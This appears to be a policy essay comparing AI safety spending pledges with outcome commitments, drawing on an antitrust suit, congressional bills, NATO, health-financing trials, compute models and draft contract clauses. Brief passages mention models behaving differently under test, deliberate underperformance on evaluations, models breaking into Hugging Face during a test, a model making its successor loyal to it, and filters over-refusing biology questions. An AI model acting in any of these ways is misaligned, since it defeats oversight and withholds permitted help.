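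Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the complaint also cites a statement, signed in July by senior employees of several labs, acknowledging the pressure on each company not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down, not to a company doing so by itself.

The weak point in the plaintiffs' case is proving that the companies had an agreement. Executives who praise the same idea on the same day have not necessarily promised each other anything, and courts require more than parallel behaviour. If the plaintiffs can prove an agreement, though, the companies can't defend it simply by arguing that it made people safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that kind of defence from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low prices would lead to dangerous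 buildings. The court said the law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is bad.

Some joint promises carry more antitrust risk than others. A shared test for dangerous capabilities resembles an ordinary technical standard, and courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition. A shared minimum for safety spending would raise every company's costs but leave them free to compete on their products. A shared limit on capabilities, or on the compute used to increase them, is the promise most likely to slow AI down, but it is also the easiest to challenge because it restricts what customers can buy.

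Amodei foresaw the problem. In his essay, he suggested that the government issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. A company can make its own policy depend on what rivals do without making an agreement with them, as Anthropic has done. But the more precisely it publishes the terms on which it would stop, the more its policy looks like an offer to them.

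A statute would avoid the difficulty, because companies that slow down to obey it are not conspiring. The plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask for such a statute.

### The bills in Congress

Earlier federal drafts would have removed some of the legal force that the states had created. A June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A Senate draft in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models and put AI companies under a duty of care, which is a duty of effort. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that this draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

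*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a briefing from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares the three leading AI bills, none of which Congress has passed. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. As of 4 December, none of the bills would override stronger state laws.

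| Bill | Who evaluates models | Safeguards | Pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal standards | No direct limit |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval needed before release | No direct limit |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government staff inside the companies | Models must meet federal standards | Limits on capability growth or on inputs to development |

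As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of these bills would make a developer spend a fixed share of its compute or budget on safety. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating inputs. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require companies to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". A limit on inputs would presumably cap the resources a company uses to make its models more capable, but it would not guarantee any for safety research.

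Whether a commitment limits capability growth or the compute used for capabilities research would matter in court. If the rule were that capabilities may not grow at more than twice their earlier rate, neither side could prove its case, because METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was too uncertain to show whether the company had passed that limit. A compute limit would lead to arguments about which work counts as capabilities research, but the logs would clearly show a large violation.

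The quoted wording also appears to have companies set their own limits. If the government could only enforce the limits they chose, the bill would share SB 53's weakness, and companies would choose lenient limits. Giving the government the power to reject a proposed limit would fix this.

Besides fining developers that broke their frameworks, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties, so a victim would not need to show that the developer had broken a promise. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the bill would include civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

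The bill's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, those other measures would apply from July 2028. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has set an earlier deadline for a narrower measure, giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

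## Which kind of commitment produces better results

Nobody has compared AI developers held to spending pledges with similar developers held to outcome commitments. But other fields have used both kinds of commitment for decades, and health researchers have compared them in randomised trials.

Enthusiasm for judging firms by results far exceeds the evidence that it works. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, called the reasons for preferring performance standards "largely theoretical and conjectural" because researchers had produced so little evidence about how these standards work in practice. Coglianese's examples are mostly failures, so they show how the standards go wrong but not how often.

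### Meeting the target and missing the purpose

*On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, The Regulatory Review's summary of the article, describes four pitfalls: conflict, fraud, teaching to the test and tunnel vision. Conflict between regulators and industry can continue under flexible rules, even though people often expect such rules to end it. For example, businesses and environmental groups have both repeatedly sued the US Environmental Protection Agency over its emissions limits.

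Volkswagen, the standard example of fraud, evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years with software that detected laboratory tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust from cars in ordinary traffic. An AI model may also behave differently when it detects a test, even if its developer did not intend this. Tests before release therefore need to be supplemented by checks outside test conditions, such as monitoring the model in real use.

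A firm can teach to the test without committing fraud. It looks for the cheapest way to satisfy the wording of a standard, and that may do little to achieve the standard's purpose.

Regulators can cause harm by focusing on one goal and neglecting others. American regulators once required containers for medicines and dangerous household products that children could not open. Adults struggled with them too, and many left the aspirin bottle open once they had opened it, which made poisoning more likely. Regulators took years to add a requirement that adults could open the containers. Early air bags had a similar problem. Regulators tested them only with dummies the size of an average man, and the bags endangered children and smaller adults. An AI developer could repeat the mistake made with the bottles by meeting a limit on dangerous answers with a filter that refuses half of all biology questions.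 Scientists might then switch to a model with no filter.

Coglianese accepts that any kind of rule can have these problems. Means standards also have failures of their own. American rules on sulphur dioxide offer a rough comparison. From 1971, new coal plants had to keep their emissions below a limit, which many could do by burning low-sulphur coal. Congress changed the law in 1977, and new plants then had to install scrubbers, which wash sulphur out of the exhaust, whatever coal they burned. This pleased the miners of high-sulphur coal but removed much of the reason to buy cleaner fuel. In 1990 Congress capped the industry's total emissions and let companies trade permits. Emissions fell ahead of schedule and the cuts cost much less than the government had predicted, partly because rail transport for low-sulphur coal became cheaper.

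The cap worked partly because meters in the chimneys recorded the gas continuously, and no comparable instrument exists for measuring the risk of an AI catastrophe.

### Houses that nobody could check

New Zealand adopted a performance standard without a good way to check performance. Its Building Act of 1991 set broad objectives, such as protecting people's health and safety, and left the methods to builders. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) describes how builders used cheap new kinds of cladding and damp got into the buildings, affecting up to 18,000 homes by some reports. Several large construction firms in Auckland went into receivership because of the expected cost of repairs.

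The Act did not require inspections during construction. Developers could ask either the local authority or a private firm to certify a building, and neither could judge how the new cladding would perform. Developers could also choose to build where the local authority was lenient. May calls the result a race to the bottom. One official inquiry found that the code had no performance objective for providing shelter, one of the main purposes of a house.

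May does not blame performance standards for the leaks themselves. Similar cladding also caused problems in Vancouver and parts of the United States, which had more prescriptive codes. Vancouver banned the method until Canada had updated its code, while New Zealand let the problem grow for years. Both of New Zealand's inquiries recommended keeping the performance approach and fixing the checks.

The private certifiers are the most worrying parallel for AI, because AI developers largely choose their own auditors, and an auditor that asks hard questions could lose clients to one that doesn't. AI auditors also have a harder task than the certifiers did, because a dangerous model may give no sign of a problem until it does serious harm, whereas damp in a wall eventually becomes visible.

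Outcome commitments are also hard to enforce when regulators lack the data to set a standard, as American meat inspection shows. Under the 1996 rules, the government could enforce a standard for *Salmonella* because scientists had good data on how much of it to expect in different kinds of meat. They lacked equivalent data for *E. coli*, so inspectors checked that plants ran the tests but could not enforce a limit on the results. Inspectors took no action over repeated problems at one ConAgra plant from January 2001, and in the summer of 2002 the company recalled 19 million pounds of beef linked to an *E. coli* outbreak. May concludes that accountability for results is the "Achilles' heel" of performance-based regulation.

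### Two percent of GDP

NATO's defence target is probably the best-known spending pledge. In 2014, a few months after Russia annexed Crimea, members that spent less than 2 percent of their GDP on defence agreed to aim for that level within ten years. Only the United States, Britain and Greece were then above it. In 2021, fewer than ten of the 30 members were above it. Most had reached it by the 2024 deadline, and NATO estimated that every member with armed forces would reach it in 2025.

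NATO's pledge nominally succeeded, but the timing suggests that spending rose mostly because of fear of Russia. It rose much faster after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Poland and the Baltic states, which border Russia or its ally Belarus, went furthest beyond the target. The pledge still had some effect, because it gave American presidents a simple figure to cite when they criticized allies that spent less.

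NATO members had some freedom over what to count as defense spending. NATO's definition includes pensions for retired soldiers. In 2015 Britain began to count several items it had previously left out, including war pensions. A parliamentary committee found that this followed NATO's rules, but without the change Britain might have missed the 2 percent target. France reached 2 percent in 2020, when the pandemic shrank its economy by more than 7 percent, and fell below it again the next year. The share of a developer's resources that goes to safety could rise in the same way if its other work shrank.

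Military capability did not closely track spending. Greece spent more than 2 percent throughout, largely because of its rivalry with Turkey, another NATO member. Denmark spent little more than 1 percent in 2014, yet it had sent troops to some of the worst fighting in Afghanistan and lost about as many soldiers per head of population as the United States. Britain met the target every year, but in 2024 a parliamentary committee still doubted that its forces could sustain a high-intensity war. The percentage was therefore a poor guide to which ally would be most useful. Money may still have made a difference, since Britain might have been even weaker had it spent less.

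In 2025 NATO members agreed on a new spending target of 5 percent of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5 percent is for core defence, and up to 1.5 percent can go to related purposes such as infrastructure and civil preparedness. Italian ministers had already suggested that a bridge to Sicily, costing more than €13 billion, had military value.

The most revealing dispute was with Spain. NATO also gives each member capability targets, which specify the forces it should provide. Spain said it could meet its targets by spending 2.1 percent, but NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, insisted it would need 3.5 percent. Spain was in effect asking to replace a spending pledge with an outcome commitment. That would be reasonable if its estimate were right, but the targets are mostly secret, so the public can compare only the percentages.

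### Paying clinics for results

Health financing comes closest to a direct test of the two kinds of commitment. In many poorer countries, governments and donors pay clinics partly by results, for example with a fixed sum for each birth that staff attend, adjusted for the quality of care. These clinics usually get extra money as well as conditions, so comparing them with ordinary clinics can't show whether the money or the conditions helped. A better trial includes a group of clinics that receives similar sums with no conditions.

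A trial in Zambia from April 2012 to June 2014 compared 30 districts in three groups, each serving between 1.2 and 1.4 million people (Zeng, Shepard and colleagues, 2018, *Cost–effectiveness of results-based financing, Zambia*). One group received money tied to agreed indicators, another received money without that condition, and the third received nothing extra. Both kinds of funding were cost-effective compared with no extra money. Most earlier trials lacked a group with unconditional funding, so they could not separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of the money (McIsaac, Kutzin and colleagues, 2018, *Results-based financing in health*).

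*The impact of performance‐based financing on the delivery of HIV testing*, by de Walque, Robyn and colleagues, describes a trial in Cameroon that randomly assigned clinics to four groups.

| Group | Extra money | Money depends on results | Extra supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unconditional money | Yes | No | Yes |
| Supervision only | No | No | Yes |
| Comparison | No | No | No |

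Payment for results increased vaccinations and the use of modern contraception relative to the comparison group, but not antenatal visits or births in clinics. Clinics given unconditional money did about as well on many of the services that improved, with no statistically significant difference. Clinics that received only supervision did no better than the comparison group. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the money itself rather than from tying it to results.

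Evidence from the Democratic Republic of Congo is more favourable to conditional funding. *Impacts of performance-based financing on health system performance* (Shapira, Clarke-Deelder and colleagues, 2023) compared payment for results with unconditional funding there. Areas paid for results scored about 3 percentage points higher on coverage of priority services and about 5 points higher on technical quality of care. These gains were useful but small compared with the remaining shortfalls.

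In 2022, a World Bank team, De Walque, Kandpal and colleagues, brought much of this evidence together in *Improving Effective Coverage in Health*. They found that packages that include performance pay can bring large gains over business as usual. But when they pooled results from Cameroon, Nigeria, Rwanda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, the benefit of the performance pay itself was less clear compared with direct funding. They suggest that reformers may need to move away from performance pay but keep other parts of the package, including money paid directly to clinics and more freedom over how to spend it. DevelopmentAid's *Focus on quality key to effective healthcare reform in developing nations* adds that the programmes treated more patients but often failed to improve the quality of care.

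One explanation is that effort was rarely the main problem. The report found that about two-thirds of what determines poor quality in primary care has nothing to do with how hard staff work (LSE interview with two of its authors, 2022). For example, a nurse without a working blood-pressure monitor can't earn a bonus for measuring blood pressure, however hard she works.

AI developers may be in a similar position on alignment. If nobody knows how to control a very capable model, a promise to have adequate controls puts pressure on developers without showing them how to do it, and funding research may be more useful. Securing model weights is more like vaccination, because people already know many of the steps and the difficulty is getting companies to take them. A commitment to a result should work better there.

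AI developers differ from the clinics in Cameroon in two ways. The clinics were short of money, whereas leading AI developers spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute. Extra funding would help a safety team only if the company was keeping it short of resources, as former staff say OpenAI did with Superalignment. The second difference, which favours outcome commitments, is the effect of missing a target. A clinic that misses its target loses a bonus, and its patients still go without good care. If a developer misses its target and keeps its promise to stop, the dangerous model does not go into use, so an outcome commitment can prevent harm even if it produces no new safeguards.

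### What a larger share might buy

No trial has measured how the share of resources a developer devotes to safety affects AI risk, so Gan's model is the nearest substitute. The lab in the model starts with half its compute on capabilities research and 5 percent on safety.

The key assumption is about how fast safety knowledge builds up. If the lab gives safety a share $s$ of its compute, it learns at a rate of

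$$y(s) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

times its rate at the 5 percent share. Half of the original learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab learns something just from watching its own models in use. The rest has diminishing returns. Raising the share from 5 to 20 percent quadruples the compute but makes learning only one and a half times as fast.

Knowledge then reduces the danger by a constant proportion each month. At the 5 percent share, this halves the monthly chance of catastrophe from a model of a given capability about every eight months. But models also become more capable, and in the starting case this raises the danger faster than knowledge reduces it.

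In Gan's model, the lab can reduce customers' services by 11.5 percent of their value over 18 months. If safety gets a constant share of compute, that share could then rise to 14.8 percent, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Lowering it to 51 percent requires a better schedule, in which safety starts with more than a third of all compute and falls back to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. The share of compute for capabilities never changes, so new capabilities arrive at the same time as they otherwise would.

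Gan also starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, which the same plan reduces to 14 percent. The model scales the danger down in every month, and in both cases the plan cuts the total danger over the period by a little under half, so this result is not additional evidence for the plan.

Gan bases the strength of the effect on a judgement by the AI Futures Project that requiring a safety case would reduce a 75 percent risk to 40 percent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be to achieve it. With this estimate, the best schedule leaves a 51 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance would be 58 percent if the pause reduced the risk only to 50 percent, and 43 percent if it reduced the risk to 30 percent.

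Larger changes in productivity matter much more. The table shows the chance of catastrophe with the original safety share and with a fixed share of 14.5 percent, taken from customers. Gan holds the models' underlying danger constant, so less productive research means a higher risk even at the start.

| Assumption about safety research | 5% of compute | 14.5% of compute |
|---|---|---|
| One and a half times as productive | 51% | 31% |
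| Gan's main case | 75% | 58% |
| Early knowledge loses half its value on the strongest models | 87% | 77% |
| Half as productive | 94% | 88% |
| A quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |

If research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the lab would keep its pledge by nearly tripling the safety share, but this would reduce the risk by only about one percentage point, and the lab would still almost certainly fail.

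Gan finds that a company loses little by fixing its share of spending for safety research early. Gan tests 13 versions of how safety research might work. In each of the ten where safety work does not advance capabilities, a share chosen in advance comes within 0.3 points of the best constant share chosen with full knowledge. But when research is unproductive, even the best share is almost useless. A company therefore need not wait for better evidence before choosing a percentage, but it can't infer from the percentage that it will be safe.

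The exceptions are the three versions in which safety work also speeds up capabilities, where the worst loss from choosing early is between about 5 and 8 points. This happens because customers get better models sooner, which makes safety research cheaper than the regulator expected. A regulator who had known this would have required more of it. A pledge could reduce the loss by setting a minimum share that can be raised later.

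Gan also asks whether the extra compute should come from customers or from capabilities research. In the main case, each unit taken from capabilities research cuts the danger 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers, because safety researchers get more time before each new capability arrives. But taking compute from capabilities research also makes customers wait longer for better models. By Gan's calculation, capabilities research becomes the better source once it uses more than about 64 percent of a lab's compute. Anthropic may be past that point, since 73 percent of its compute does not serve paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts, but that share includes free users and some safety work.

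Slowing capabilities research does not always help, because the lab spends longer at each dangerous level of capability and may learn too little about safety in the extra time. If safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, taking compute from capabilities research becomes less effective than taking it from customers. If the lab learns nothing, moving compute from capabilities to safety makes a catastrophe more likely.

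Gan's model does not include a limit on risk, so it cannot show whether a spending pledge works better than one. A companion paper, Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), studies a regulator that promises both a maximum level of danger and a date for finishing. Because the lab's compute keeps growing, it can start capabilities work late and still finish on the usual schedule using a small share of its compute, while the rest goes to building protection. A limit on risk could therefore lead a lab to spend far more on safety than a typical pledge requires, if somebody could measure the risk.

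### How much a safety share slows progress

The cost in speed is easier to estimate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple relation for progress in AI software:

$$\text{progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

Labour means research work by people or AI, and compute means the computing power they use for experiments. If a lab moves a quarter of its capabilities compute to safety and leaves labour unchanged, its capabilities progress slows by about 12 percent ($0.75^{0.45} = 0.88$). Work that would have taken a year takes nearly 14 months.

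In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, a quarter of the compute used for capabilities R&D would be 16 percent of all compute. Moving that quarter to non-capabilities research would raise such research from 4 to 20 percent of the total. On these numbers, a company could promise a fifth of its compute to safety and lose less than two months of progress a year.

| Change in capabilities research | Pace compared with before |
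|---|---|
| A quarter of the compute moves to safety | 12% slower |
| A quarter of the compute and of the labour move | 25% slower |
| Compute falls from 66% to 20% of the lab's total | 42% slower |
| A quarter of the compute moves, but AI doubles the labour | 29% faster |

The last row is the most realistic for 2026. If AI doubled a lab's research labour, the lab would have to cut its capabilities compute by 57 percent to hold its progress to the old pace. With a fixed safety share, the lab would progress more slowly than it could have, but outsiders would still see it accelerate.

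It is also hard to hold labour constant when AI does much of the work, because AI researchers run on the same chips as the experiments. A lab that cuts compute by a quarter for both its experiments and its AI researchers is closer to the second row.

Tadepalli took the formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers whether AI could have made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, which Greenblatt thought very unlikely. Even if it had, progress would be only about 2.1 times as fast under the formula unless compute also grew. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong reason to expand its R&D compute as its researchers became more productive. Allowing for that reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's guess of 80 percent to less than half, and strengthens the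 case for rules that restrict R&D compute.

The exponents are assumptions, but a different formula would barely change the result for a modest pledge. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general formula, in which the ease of replacing compute with labour can vary. Under this formula, losing a quarter of its compute slows a lab by 12 percent if replacement is fairly easy (an elasticity of 2) and by 13 percent if it is hard (an elasticity of 0.5). A cut from 66 to 20 percent of the total slows the lab by between 36 and 51 percent, depending on the elasticity. Disagreement over compute bottlenecks therefore matters more for proposals to slow AI drastically than for a 20 percent pledge.

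Fast growth in compute soon offsets a modest cut to capabilities research. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If its research compute also grew fourfold a year, capabilities research would recover from a 25% cut in compute in about two and a half months.

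Whether the slowdown lasts after that is disputed. Under Tadepalli's relation, the lab progresses 12 percent more slowly than it otherwise would for as long as it keeps the lower share. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) ties growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete to the growth of compute, not its level. If that is right, a single cut delays progress by a few months, and growth then returns to its old rate. To slow AI for longer, a rule would have to keep reducing the capabilities share or limit the growth of compute.

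### The returns to safety research

Whether the 12 percent slowdown is worth it depends on what the safety researchers learn. At 88 percent of its old pace, the lab spends about 14 percent longer at each level of capability. If all the danger came from time spent at each level, the extra research would have to cut the monthly danger by 12 percent to break even. If half came from time and half from gains in capability, a cut of about 6 percent would be enough.

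That target is easy to meet on Gan's assumptions. Moving a quarter of the capabilities compute to safety research would raise the safety share from 5 to 17.5 percent, and the extra knowledge would reduce the monthly danger by 12 percent after about three and a half months. If safety research were a tenth as productive, the same reduction would take almost three years, much longer than the 18 months Gan allows for the whole transition.

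To choose between those cases, a developer would need to know how much a given piece of safety work reduces the danger, whether the benefit lasts as models become more capable, and how much of the work depends on compute. Some of it may depend mainly on good ideas, or on waiting for the results of earlier experiments, and a larger share of chips would help little with either.

Gan lists four things researchers would have to measure to test the model: research compute, customers' use of compute, progress in capability, and the rate at which particular safety work reduces the assessed danger. Developers such as Anthropic have begun to publish rough figures for the first three, but nobody has a general estimate of the fourth.

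The available evidence concerns particular safeguards. In January 2025 Anthropic reported that new filters had cut the success rate of automated attempts to get past Claude's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 percent. The filters added about 24 percent to the compute needed to run the model, but a year later Anthropic described an improved version that added only about 1 percent. The research clearly succeeded, but the result concerns one kind of misuse, and no one can convert it into a change in the chance of catastrophe.

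The improved filters also make it harder to judge safety by spending. If a company counted filters toward its pledge, replacing the old version with the new one would reduce its safety share, even though its customers were at least as well protected. It would then have to find another safety use for the compute or break its promise. An outcome commitment that specified how well the filters must work would let the company use the saved compute for other purposes.

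## Commitments that combine spending and results

A single policy can reserve compute for research whose results nobody can specify in advance and require results where people already know how to achieve them. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal for slowing frontier AI in the United States is the most detailed plan that moves from shares of compute to a limit on risk. It appeared a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI internationally.

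### Four ways to slow down

The plan has four options, in rough order of difficulty.

| Option | Example of the rule | What auditors check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | No improvement to frontier models, including internal ones | That all compute serves customers |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers, 25% for safety research | How the company divides its compute |
| Limit on models used for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models take part in research |
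| Maximum risk | Less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | What outside assessors conclude, and how the company uses AI in research |

The pause is a stopgap until rules that allow training are ready. The project would skip it if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away.

The minimum shares would leave 5 percent of compute for capabilities research, compared with 66 percent in Dean and Larsen's example of a company that isn't pacing. The project assumes that safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, for an effective total of 10 percent. Under Tadepalli's formula, a drop from 66 to 10 percent cuts the pace of capabilities research to about 43 percent of what it was, if research labour stays the same. If AI did all the research and lost compute in the same proportion, the pace would fall to 15 percent. The government would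 measure how capable the models were, perhaps with the ECI, and adjust the minimum shares.

The nine-month rule is an alternative to the minimum shares, and its effect depends on how useful AI is for research. The rule barely slows a company if this year's models speed up research by only 5 percent compared with those from nine months earlier, but it halves the company's research speed if they double it. People who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development can therefore accept the rule without expecting it to slow research much. The rule also postpones the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. But a commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment, and that nobody could say exactly when training ends. Developers often keep adjusting a model after its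 release, so the nine months could start on any of several dates.

For the risk limit, several assessors with the access of an employee would forecast each company's risk over a set period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The project's example starts from the 18-month transition and 75 percent chance of catastrophe that Gan adopted, and supposes that good regulation could reduce the chance to about 40 percent. With three frontier companies, it calculates, that means roughly 1 percent per company per month. Over 18 months the total comes to

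$$1 - 0.99^{3 \times 18} \approx 42\%$$

If regulation extended the transition to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of 60 percent. A monthly limit therefore needs to be paired with a cap on total risk. Otherwise, a rule that slows development could allow more danger overall. The project admits that even 1 percent a month is enormously high by aviation standards, since American rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

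### Why start with proxies?

The AI Futures Project calls the first three options imperfect proxies for lowering risk. Suppose a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model. If the company allocates its compute in the required shares, it would satisfy the second option even if it left the model running. Under a risk limit, the assessors would raise their estimates, and the company would have to withdraw the model or show that it had the problem under control.

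A risk limit also rewards safer designs. Under the minimum shares, a company gains nothing by adopting a training method that is ten times less efficient but produces models people can understand. Under a risk limit, that method might be the only way to keep training. Fixed shares also provide most of their extra time while models are relatively weak, but the project would rather have it later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI could help with safety research.

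It nevertheless recommends starting with the simpler options, because a risk limit depends on assessors who can produce sound numerical estimates. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and a government could use the assessors' judgement to punish a company it disliked. A minimum share applies equally to everyone, and an official who ignores a data centre full of forbidden work is easier to catch than a biased assessor.

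There is also a case for keeping a guaranteed spending share after the risk limit takes effect, because it would protect long-run safety research. The project notes that assessments of near-term risk may give companies too little reason to pay for this research. A company could stay under this month's limit by adding monitors while neglecting the research it will need in two years.

### Do safeguard rules need limits on inputs?

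In November, Lifland argued that every pacing proposal the project had seriously considered requires limits on inputs, even when it looks like a rule about safeguards. A developer that lacks the required safeguards has to stop something, and somebody has to confirm that it has stopped.

The argument holds for rules about training. If an inspector finds a developer's security inadequate and orders it to stop a large training run, the developer could continue the run in another data centre or on rented chips. To confirm the halt, the inspector would have to account for all the developer's compute. The argument also holds for many rules about internal use. A developer could monitor every copy of a model that the auditor knows about and run an unmonitored copy elsewhere.

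A regulator can check compliance with a rule on release alone without a log of the company's chips, because anyone can see whether a model is on sale. It still needs the results of safety tests, and it may lack the staff or authority to enforce the rule. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that requires a government evaluation before release but lets the developer go ahead if the evaluators miss a deadline. Even if they meet it, they have no power to block a release. If ten models arrive in a quarter and the evaluators can test only six, the other four can be released untested, and better accounting of compute would not prevent this.

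Release rules don't need compute accounts because they leave out much of the danger. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test at OpenAI, so no release rule would have applied to them.

Lifland's argument also assumes that a developer without safeguards must stop. A law could instead fine it $10 million a day. This would be easier to enforce because inspectors would only have to check the safeguards, but a rich company could pay to continue. Lifland recognises that if the government switched off every chip, nobody would have to check how the company was dividing its compute.

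Even where stopping is essential, the required checks can be simpler than a full audit. To confirm that no large training run is under way, an auditor needs an inventory of chips and a way to recognise such a run, but doesn't have to decide whether small experiments count as safety research. However, if the developer is allowed to keep working on the missing safeguards, as it normally should be, the auditor must distinguish that work from forbidden capabilities research. A pause with an exemption for safety work therefore needs much of the same auditing as a spending pledge.

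Dean and Larsen think any proposal that slows AI must either reduce an input or make companies use their inputs less efficiently, for example by forbidding models to reason in a form that people can't read. They consider compute accounts necessary for limits on compute and "highly desirable" for the other measures. This slightly weaker claim fits the exceptions better than the claim that every safeguard rule needs compute accounts.

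### Shares that rise with capability

A commitment can also make the amount of spending depend on a result. In November 2026, ptd proposed that developers give 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the ECI, with the share rising further as models improve.

The 25 percent comes from the cost of safety at nuclear plants, and the 205 from a comparison of disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from the 2026 Binance hack, arguably the worst AI attack so far, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. ptd then assumes that danger doubles with every five points, because five points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete. With the middle estimate for the hack, $4.5 billion, AI would match Chernobyl at a score of

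$$169 + 5\log_2\!\left(\frac{700}{4.5}\right) \approx 205$$

AI developers should, on this proposal, spend like the nuclear industry once AI can do as much damage as a nuclear accident. But ptd concedes that the doubling assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the threshold depends on it. The threshold would be 191 if danger doubled every three points and 242 if it doubled every ten. The higher figure is well above 210, the level at which AI would outdo top experts by the estimate ptd uses. The calculation also attributes the hack to the capability of the best public model, although Binance's defences presumably mattered too.

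A threshold of 205 leaves little time for research. On Anthropic's version of the index, 1.5 points was about a month of progress. If the ECI moved at the same rate, the developer would have just over three months between 205 and 210. Builders, by contrast, pay for a reactor's safety features before they start it. ptd accepts that the demand is far too weak and likens it to "a bad joke" next to plans that limit research to less than 20 percent of compute. But ptd thinks companies might agree to it.

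A gradual increase would also be harder to game than a single jump. Suppose the required share is 5 percent at a score of 170 and rises steadily to 25 percent at 205:

$$s(C) = 5 + \frac{20}{35}\,(C - 170)$$

A developer that understates its score by one point then saves about 0.6 percent of its compute. If the required share instead jumps from 5 to 25 percent at a score of 205, a developer that reports 204 saves 20 percent of its compute. The AI Futures Project expects that companies might make models underperform on tests to avoid stricter limits. It thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models on the tested tasks and having AI review the company's research for signs of tampering.

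The rule must also specify whose score counts. If each company's share depends on its own best model, the leader pays the most, which makes it easier for the others to catch up. If the share depends on the best model anywhere, every company pays more as soon as one advances. The second version puts a heavy burden on a company that is behind, but removes its reason to hide its progress.

### Three clauses for the same developer

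A spending clause that closes most of the gaps in OpenAI's 2023 pledge might read:

> Each quarter, the Developer will use at least 20 percent of its compute, owned or rented, for safety research, measured in H100-equivalent hours. Monitoring does not count. Research that also improves capabilities counts only if the Developer publishes it. An outside auditor will check and publish the share. If the Developer falls short, it will add twice the shortfall to the next quarter's requirement.

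An outcome clause could be as short:

> An outside assessor will test each model every month during training. If the assessor cannot rule out that a model meets the threshold, the Developer will not train it further, use it or release it until the assessor confirms that the agreed safeguards work. The Developer may still test the model and build its safeguards.

A combined clause has to connect the two:

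> The Developer will use at least 10 percent of its compute for safety research. If the assessor cannot rule out that a model meets the threshold, the Developer will not train, release or do capabilities research with any such model, including another company's, until the assessor confirms that the agreed safeguards work. Until then it will use at least 25 percent of its compute for safety research and at most 20 percent for capabilities research. The capabilities limit rises to 40 percent if the assessor confirms that a rival has released a comparable model without the safeguards. An outside auditor will check these compute shares every two weeks. The Developer will give six months' notice before weakening this clause.

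Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute a week, of which customers and other uses take 35 in every case. Its new model may be able to automate most AI research, which is the threshold. The agreed safeguards, monitoring of everything the model does and stronger security for its weights, are twelve weeks from ready. A rival released a comparable model eight weeks ago without these safeguards.

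| | Spending clause | Outcome clause | Combined clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new model | The developer may use and release it now | Blocked for 12 weeks | Blocked for 12 weeks |
| Safety research | Stays at 20 units | Stays at 5 units | Rises from 10 to 25 units |
| Capabilities research | Stays at 45 units | Stays at 60 units, on other models | Falls from 55 to 40 units |
| Easiest escape | Relabel other work as safety | Move to a similar model | Relabel capabilities work |

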